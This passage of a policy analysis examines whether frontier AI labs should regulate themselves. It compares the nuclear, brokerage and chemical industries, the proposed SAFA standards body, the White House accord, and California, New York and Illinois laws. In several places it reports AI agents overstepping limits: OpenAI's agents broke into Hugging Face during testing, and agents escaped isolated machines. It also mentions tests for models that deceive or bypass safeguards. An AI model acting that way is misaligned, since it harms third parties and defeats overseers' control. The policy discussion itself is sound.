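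The association later addressed an obvious weakness by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 factories. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without figures for companies outside the programme, this doesn't show that Responsible Care caused the fall.

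### How frontier AI compares

Responsible Care looks worst partly because it is the easiest to study. Many companies stayed out, and the law made both members and non-members report their emissions, so researchers could compare the two groups. INPO and FINRA might look less impressive if researchers could test them the same way. Still, the differences between the cases fit what the economics would predict, and they suggest several conditions that a body for frontier AI would need to meet.

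Self-regulation has worked where a government regulator stood behind it. The nuclear industry's INPO had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the brokerage industry's FINRA has the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Deepwater Horizon commission describes two cases in which agencies stepped back. In 2004 the SEC began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. The SEC's chairman abandoned it during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed." The Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating toxic coal ash after electric utilities promised to manage it under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

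Frontier developers face less predictable regulation. No American agency licenses their models, although the Commerce Department's order in June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Companies have more reason to follow their own rules when they know what will happen if they don't. Because the June order was improvised, developers know that the government can act but have little idea when it will.

**Compulsory membership.** The law requires brokers to join FINRA, but nuclear utilities had to join INPO mainly because their insurer required it. Nobody can force frontier developers to join a similar body in this way, because they can operate without insurance, and cloud providers that jointly refused to supply them could be taking part in an illegal boycott.

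A voluntary body can also attract companies that want to look better than they are, as Responsible Care apparently did. The Frontier Model Forum shows no sign of this so far, since its members disclosed more than the other companies that made promises to the White House.

Foreign competitors are harder to include. A foreign broker that wants American customers has to follow American rules, but anyone can download an open model from a Chinese developer. Thomas accepts that a determined user will get around any block, and expects rules for foreign models to work better on businesses than on individuals. An American standard would still protect American weights, but that protection would be less useful if a careless lab abroad had an equivalent model.

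Nuclear operators extended peer inspection across political divides. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, they founded a world association that included Soviet plants. But those operators weren't competing for the same customers, and their governments weren't racing to build the most powerful reactor.

Responsible Care's results after 2005 suggest that outside certification is not enough. The certifiers examined companies' management systems, while the researchers measured emissions and accidents, and a company can have excellent paperwork without reducing either very much. By contrast, INPO's inspectors knew the work, watched people run the plant, and reported to executives who could replace its managers.

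Frontier labs could copy the close observation used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) more easily than its use of peers from other companies as inspectors. Most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so an engineer could learn a great deal from visiting another utility's plant without helping his own employer take its customers. Rival AI labs have far more to hide from each other. The official in charge of American offshore drilling raised a similar objection to creating a body like INPO for oil companies.

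Permanent inspectors, like FINRA's, would be safer than engineers on loan. They would be expensive, but companies that spend billions of dollars training models could afford them. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost about as much as INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million, which paid for about 400 employees.

**Members need to believe that penalties will be imposed.** FINRA can ban a broker because customers have thousands of others to choose from. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, by Thomas's estimate, and banning one could remove a product that millions of people and much of the government rely on. Members might therefore not take the threat of a ban seriously. Smaller penalties that rise with each violation would be more believable. These could include higher fees, extra inspections and limits on the use of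 a particular model.

A self-regulatory body could also watch a dozen labs much more closely than the thousands of brokers among whom Madoff hid. With so few members, the largest companies may care enough about the result to contribute more than their share, as King and Lenox expected of the biggest chemical makers.

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal each damaged the reputation of a whole industry, though only one company had failed. AI developers share some of this risk, since an incident at one lab can lead to new rules for all of them. But a lab can also gain from a rival's incident because customers can switch to its models the same day, whereas most customers of a badly run nuclear utility couldn't switch to another supplier.

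Concern for reputation also pushes companies to prevent only the failures that people can see. An agent that breaks into another company is visible and costly to its owner, as a chemical explosion is. The public may never find out about a quiet theft of model weights, and much of the harm falls on others, as with pollution. An industry body might therefore do better at preventing embarrassing incidents than the most dangerous ones. King and Lenox warned that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image without fixing the problem. For a similar reason, the Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry's safety body to be separate from the industry's main lobbying group.

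AI changes faster than any of the four industries, which makes it harder for rules to keep up. American nuclear plants use a small number of known designs. The payment card council published a major revision in March 2022 and gave companies until March 2025 to meet some of its requirements. At the pace AISI estimated in February, AI's ability to attack computer systems would double more than seven times in three years.

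FINRA's procedure for minor changes is a more promising model. An AI standards body could update its simulated attacks immediately, and a government supervisor would have 60 days to reverse the change. Requirements for buildings and hardware would still need years of notice.

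## Should the leading developers write the standards themselves?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body to write common standards for frontier AI, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the original version in July 2026, under federal supervision. News reports in September described a version with no government supervision. By early December the companies had apparently not launched it, and most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed sources. The leading developers know more than anyone about running a frontier lab, so they will have to do much of the drafting. It is more doubtful that they should also have the final say, because a standard written for their benefit would leave out protection that is worth more to the public than to them.

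### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published the plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to create a standards body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that works under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models.

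The body would choose a set of tests, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests, such as whether a model can assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other tests would check for deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Hassabis suggested revising the tests about every three months, and eventually keeping some secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

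Once the process had proved reliable, developers could release a model in the United States only if it passed. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

The plan does less for the security of the labs themselves. Hassabis would encourage them to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet key staff, but only the assessment of models would become compulsory. A review in the last month before release would also come too late for some of the worst failures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and model weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also notes that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models.

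The proposal quickly won support. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman had endorsed it, along with Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger regulator, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air travel. The regulator would have the power to block a model's release from the day it opened. Hassabis's version would be easier to start, but its strength depends on somebody making it compulsory later.

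### Why the version with federal oversight stalled

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described the Trump administration's response as very positive. Three days after he published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The White House got as far as drafting an executive order to set up a regulator run jointly with industry.

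There are two explanations for why the order stalled. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the plan. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right, since opposition from two prominent executives would have helped any official who already disliked the idea. But both come from the same unnamed sources, so neither confirms the other.

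According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The president's views probably undermined that order. In mid-September, he dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Some people who want strict standards were also glad to keep the White House out. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A president could use such a regulator to favour some developers over others, so the concern is reasonable. A body run by three developers would avoid that danger, but it wouldn't be independent in the sense Gadinis intended.

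### From private talks to SAFA

The three companies were already discussing a standards body when Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He thought AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer, and that commercial competition could make its risks worse. He called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call to slow down.

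On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. Other details of the plan are less well established.

The name SAFA and the timetable are less certain because they come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September and based on people familiar with the matter. The companies reportedly hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

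A working group was also discussing who might lead it. The candidates included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

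Candidates from both parties would help SAFA survive a change of government. The scientific candidates are well qualified, but both would have conflicts of interest. METR already assesses the companies that would fund SAFA, and might want SAFA's accreditation. Christiano has ties to one of the founding companies and to a government office whose work SAFA might duplicate. These conflicts need not disqualify either candidate, since few people both understand frontier models and have no connection to a lab, but SAFA would need clear rules about which decisions they must stay out of.

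No launch, chief executive, member list or charter appears to have become public between October and early December. In the table, the middle column comes from Hassabis's text and the right-hand column from the September news reports.

| | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Oversees the body and helps with national-security tests | None |
| What counts as a frontier model | Any model above a score that the body sets | A similar approach, but no agreed score |
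| Testing | Developers submit models up to 30 days before release | SAFA supports outside testers and may also run tests |
| Open-source developers | Representatives on the board | Mostly outside the first assessments, with membership rules undecided |
| Penalty for failing | Eventually, no release in the US market | Not set out |

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the first of SAFA's four functions would be to support outside testing of models before release. Common methods would make the results easier to compare. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests, and OpenAI's automatic grader scored Claude's polite refusals unfairly. A shared body could find such a mistake once and correct it for everyone.

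SAFA would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. If every developer had to record any agent that got onto the internet from a supposedly isolated machine, the early signs that one OpenAI team saw in May might have reached someone who understood them. Reports to SAFA wouldn't replace those the law requires. The companies would have to decide whether SAFA received the reports or only defined their contents. Developers might be reluctant to report their failures to a body that their rivals run.

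SAFA could also spell out how companies should keep the safety promises they have already made. This could be the most useful of the four functions, and probably the cheapest. Wang and colleagues had to write their own yes-or-no questions before they could check whether companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. SAFA could write such questions itself, and companies that had already made the promises in public would find it awkward to object.

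Finally, SAFA would accredit auditors. There are too few qualified people, and a recognised qualification might attract more. But the labs would fund the organisation that decides who may inspect them. An auditor who expected to lose accreditation after a harsh report would have a good reason to write a milder one. A separate panel with no current employees of the developers could make these decisions and publish its reasons whenever it withdrew an accreditation.

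### What the companies have not settled

The working group was still debating whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI already tests frontier models, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests, and some wanted additional tests. (In October, the UK institute referred to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI's new name.) Extra tests could find dangers that CAISI misses, but they would also give another organisation access to unreleased models, creating another target for thieves.

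A sensible division would leave CAISI the tests that depend on classified information, such as details of real attacks by foreign states, because SAFA would have no obvious way to get that information without a government partner. SAFA could concentrate on how the labs protect weights and contain their agents, which CAISI's tests of models don't cover.

The definition of a frontier developer is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be part of the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Which developers are covered depends largely on whether the threshold stays fixed or moves with the best models. Suppose the best model scores 70 on SAFA's tests this year and a small company's model scores 50. A year later, the best scores 100 and the small company's scores 75. A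 fixed threshold of 60 would now include the small company. A threshold set 15 points below the best model would still exclude it, even though its model now scores higher than the best model did a year earlier.

For security, a fixed threshold is usually the better choice, since stolen weights don't become harmless when someone else builds a stronger model. The EU Code's exception for models no better than those already free to download would still make sense. Over time, a fixed threshold would cover more small companies, so SAFA would need cheaper ways for them to comply.

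Developers might also manipulate their scores. Hassabis wanted secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to do well on them, but a company that hopes to avoid the rules would want its model to do badly. He expected companies to seek the title of "Frontier Lab" for its prestige. That may be true of a company with government customers, but probably not of one that can barely afford the security.

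The largest gap concerns punishment. According to Stan, SAFA's enforcement powers have "not been set out". Hassabis's plan would exclude offenders from the US market, which would require a law. A private body could publish failures or withdraw a certificate, but competition law makes it risky for members to jointly refuse to deal with an offender. Expelling a founder would also be awkward, because SAFA would lose all its influence over that lab and, if the three founders paid equal shares, a third of its budget.

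### What the companies did in the meantime

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA. The president published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and it is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

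The signatories promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to have an independent committee of each company's board review reports on the company's internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement. The president praised the companies' "self-policing".

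The promise about staff authority addresses a weakness. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. But a board committee can only act on what reaches it, and the warning signs in May did not reach the committee.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation, but one that left questions open. SAFA could answer some of them. Six companies have agreed to independent audits but have no common definition of what an audit must cover or how independent the auditor must be. Meta and Nvidia are among the six, so the two chief executives who opposed the executive order have accepted some shared commitments, and Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was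 "a start".

Anthropic went further on its own. Amodei announced on 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay is meant to let Anthropic improve its security and its work on making models behave as intended. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

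The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably this small because other labs would keep working. The delay could do more for security. If Anthropic uses the time to protect the next model's weights, the protection works whatever its rivals do, so a company acting alone can achieve more on security than on the pace of development.

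Altman promised the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards. OpenAI published its proposal for industry-wide capability limits on the same day as Amodei's second essay.

That essay also proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs with employee-level access, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and a slower pace overall. The head of one of SAFA's founding companies therefore wants the law to require some of what SAFA would ask for on a voluntary basis.

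### The case for an industry body

The developers' best claim to writing the standards is their knowledge. Their engineers know which permissions an agent needs and which limits would stop research. An outsider might require a measure that looks strict but does little, or one that every lab would quietly work around. The AI Security Institute, one of the best-staffed government testers, said in October that it wanted to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort and wasn't seeking to impose requirements. It hopes that good practice will later inform formal standards. The developers' knowledge is a strong reason for them to help draft the rules, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone, since a government or an independent board can also consult their engineers.

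Supporters also expect an industry body to act quickly. Revising the rules every three months would suit a field in which a test can go out of date in that time. An industry body may well revise rules faster than a government, but rivals can be slow to agree on the first set. Nearly five months after Hassabis proposed a body that might open within months, the three companies had yet to announce one. The Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year to agree on how to share information.

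Money is less of a problem. If 100 good AI engineers cost about $100 million a year, as Thomas estimates, three founding companies could pay about $33 million each, which is little compared with the billions they spend on training. A government agency would need funding from Congress and would struggle to match the salaries.

The companies can also point out that the government has done very little. In September the president opposed new federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made a congressional AI task force's proposals obsolete. A voluntary standard could start protecting weights while Congress argued, and legislators could later adopt the parts that worked. But it could also give legislators an excuse to wait, as the electric utilities' voluntary plan for coal ash did before the dam in Tennessee collapsed.

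### The case against

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who gets to take part, and whose interests they protect. Some people in the industry similarly fear that SAFA would become a barrier to new competitors, especially those with open models.

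Hassabis addressed part of this in July. His plan exempted models below the frontier, which would cover most start-ups and universities, and any company could qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model. Gomez also has interests of his own, since Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, and a demanding standard might burden Cohere more than its rivals. But an exemption for small companies gives them no influence over the rules they will face when they grow.

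Developers of open models can't recall a model or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it, and rules about guarding weights make no sense after publication. If closed labs write a standard around monitoring customers and blocking accounts, no open developer could meet it, however careful. A fair standard would require open developers to test more before release, because release is irreversible, and to protect the weights well until then.

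Huang rejected the alarm behind the effort. At a conference on 14 September, he called the prediction that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science." Two weeks later, at the White House, he said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. His company sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal of money. Still, his argument has some force against limits on how capable models may become. It has much less against a security standard, which doesn't depend on any prediction about human extinction. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company, and thieves would want valuable weights even if AI never became more dangerous than it is today.

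Zuckerberg has also expressed doubts about new AI regulation, according to 李. Meta has reason to be wary of SAFA as well, because Meta could later have to follow standards that three competitors wrote. The three companies could address this concern by inviting Meta to help write the standards now.

Other critics think self-regulation is too weak. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea at a conference in Amsterdam. The developers partly agree. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry practices that develop alongside government oversight. Their argument defends the plan Hassabis published in July, but not a body without any oversight. Gates's remark is also compatible with an industry body as one part of a larger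 system, which is roughly what Hassabis proposed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. A company in the lead might gain from slowing everyone down. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it, and says the company has tried to put caution ahead of profit. Its decision to delay its own training is some evidence of that, because the delay sets Anthropic back and doesn't bind anyone else. But a standard has to work even if the companies behind it are less scrupulous or change their leaders.

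The conflict of interest would exist even if every executive were sincere. In the earlier example of two labs, a standard designed for their joint benefit would include fully effective protection only if it cost each lab less than 64. Including the public's expected loss of 640 would raise that limit to 384 per lab. SAFA could be honest, expert and well run, and still leave out most of the expensive protection that the public needs. Its standards would probably be strong on measures such as encryption and two-person approval, and weakest on the isolated networks that would slow down research.

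The public also has no say in SAFA. That matters little for choosing an encryption method, but it matters a good deal for deciding how much risk of theft is acceptable or whether to coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis himself wrote that technologists alone should not settle the wider economic and philosophical questions about AI, and how much danger other people should have to bear seems to be a similar question.

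One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason, according to 李. Companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation because people are worried, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum already shares threat information and has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, so SAFA would have to do something the Forum doesn't. It could check whether members meet a standard, but issuing another set of recommendations wouldn't be enough.

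### Could a better design meet the objections?

Independent directors are the most obvious remedy. Suppose SAFA had nine directors: three from the founding companies, two from smaller or open-source developers, and four independents. Under a simple majority, the founders would need two more votes to pass or block a rule. A two-thirds requirement would make costly security rules easier to stop, because the founders would need only one more vote to block them. Since an industry body is more likely to adopt too little security than too much, a simple majority seems better.

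Who chooses the independent directors matters as much as how many there are. If the founders appoint them and decide whether to renew their terms, directors who want to stay will hesitate to upset the founders. An outside nominating panel and a single fixed term would help. FINRA bars its public governors from having material business ties to brokers. SAFA could similarly bar its independent directors from owning shares in AI companies, though that would exclude many of the most knowledgeable people.

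Seats for smaller firms would address Gomez's complaint about participation, and an open, balanced procedure would also improve SAFA's position under competition law. But the seats wouldn't necessarily make the standard stronger, because a small company has even more reason than a large one to vote against an expensive measure. Its director might protect competition while siding with the founders on cost, so the independents would have to represent everyone else.

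Published votes would let outsiders see whether a company that praised security in public had opposed it in private. SAFA could publish votes on general rules, with reasons, and keep votes on a particular lab's weaknesses confidential until the lab had fixed them. Some directors might then settle matters before the meeting and vote unanimously, so SAFA should also publish the drafts and the objections to them. Company directors should not vote on whether a competitor complies.

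Funding gives the founders influence that no voting rule removes. If twelve members split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay about $8.3 million, which a company with $100 million in revenue could hardly afford. Fees proportional to revenue would solve that problem, but SAFA would then depend almost entirely on a few large companies, any of which could threaten to stop paying. Members could reduce that risk by committing money several years ahead. The Frontier Model Forum's members already commit theirs for at least three years.

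A good design could prevent much of the self-dealing that worries Gomez, but it can't stop members from leaving. In the example, a lab that drops its security while its rival stays secure takes on an expected loss of 40. If the standard costs 60, the lab saves 20 by leaving, so it will stay only if membership is worth more than 20 in other ways, perhaps because customers insist on a certificate or insurers charge certified labs less. Independent directors who counted the public's losses could reasonably vote for protection that cost each lab 300, but membership would then have to be worth more than 260. Customers and insurers might make up a difference of 20, but closing a gap of 260 would probably require a law.

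## Should governments write the standards, and which governments?

Governments can compel unwilling developers to take part, and they can consider losses that an industry body has reason to ignore. They are therefore better suited to decide how much security the public needs, though not necessarily to choose the technical measures. In December 2026, the binding rules for frontier developers come mainly from the European Union and a few American states. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements and sudden interventions, and no international body can set a security standard or check that developers meet it.

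### What Washington can and cannot compel

CAISI belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff test models before release for how useful they would be in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons. They can do this because major developers have signed voluntary agreements, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. CAISI has no power to demand a model, inspect a data centre, order a repair or impose a fine.

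Its independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at what appears to be the renamed CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Testers who answer to political staff may find it harder to deliver an awkward result about a favoured company.

The main federal measure is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

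Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get the model early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

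This framework gives defenders a head start against a dangerous model but does little to prevent its theft, because the order requires safeguards for what developers hand to the government but sets no minimum for how developers protect their own model weights. The framework also defines covered models by hacking ability alone, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

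The order states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet later that month the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Axios counts a second improvised intervention over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies can plan for a strict rule they have read much more easily than for a voluntary system whose operators may suddenly restrict a product.

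Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories of the White House accord of 29 September agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

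The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company also writes its own minimum, so six auditors could end up checking against six different standards. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, according to the accord itself, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

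### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law lets each company decide how strong that protection should be.

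A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The law's definition of an incident is narrow for security. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign spy could copy a company's best model and the company would not have to tell California under this law until someone was hurt. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have had to fit a separate category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

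New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, explains that developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect the same day, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster. If auditors check each company only against its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy.

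The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies an expense they may not be able to afford, but revenue is a poor guide to whether a company's weights are worth stealing. A company with little to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a very capable model and stay below the threshold for years.

### What Congress might add

In June a bipartisan draft would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The leading proposals of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. The newsletter Transformer compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

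Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

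Evaluators inside the labs would improve security the most. They could see how a company isolates its agents during training and testing, long before any decision about release. Liability would also have given Hugging Face a clearer claim after the July attack. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, AI's ability to attack computer systems would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

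None of the three is law. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would normally still need President Trump's signature. Rugaber and colleagues reported that in September he promised never to hold back AI's growth.

### What the companies want from government

Amodei argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that frontier models should go through compulsory testing and auditing, as aircraft do. He explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had worried that rules written too early would miss the real dangers, so it supported laws, including the three state laws, that made companies disclose their safety procedures and incidents. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model persuaded him that disclosure was no longer enough.

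Under his plan, a qualified outsider would test any model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring those three dangers sooner. The government could block or reverse a release only because of one of these risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their weights, commission regular simulated attacks on their own systems, and work with the government against the most capable attackers.

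That duty to guard the weights would apply whether or not a model had been released. Hassabis's plan is weaker here because it would make only the assessment of finished models compulsory. The comparison with aviation is less reassuring about expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work to certify aircraft, partly because it cannot match their knowledge. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that the agency had delegated too much to Boeing. An AI regulator short of specialists would also be tempted to delegate its work to the developers.

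OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argues for building on what already exists. The company wants a lasting federal framework and a stronger CAISI, which would test frontier systems and support independent assessors. A network of similar institutes in other countries would then agree on methods and accept one another's evidence. OpenAI says testing by CAISI and its British counterpart has already led to improvements in the company's systems. The proposal does not include giving CAISI the power to stop a release.

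OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also proposed a more ambitious plan. Axios reports that he modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, while Amodei and Hassabis modeled their plans on other institutions.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Federal Aviation Administration | FINRA | IAEA |
| Main authority | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | An international forum led by the United States |
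| Start | Power to block a release from the first day | Voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory | Certification of countries, companies and safety standards |
| Pressure on those who refuse | No release | Eventually, no access to the US market | Limited access to frontier models and markets |

All three companies want outsiders to test frontier models before they are released to the public, the United States to take the lead, and the rules to cover only a small class of very capable models. Axios notes that these companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, which start-ups would find much harder. That is a reason to keep the standard affordable for start-ups.

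### How the EU wrote its Code

The EU's Code of Practice is the best example so far of rules that officials, independent experts and companies produced together. The AI Act of 2024 gave the European Commission's AI Office until May 2025 to have a code ready. The office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical ways to reduce severe risks.

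Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment on three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The developers did know most about the systems, and they would have to carry out the rules. But the final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, no longer included the March draft's minimum of RAND's SL3, and outsiders can't easily tell who successfully argued for removing it.

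Developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies. One that refuses has to convince the Commission that its own measures are adequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3 per cent is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

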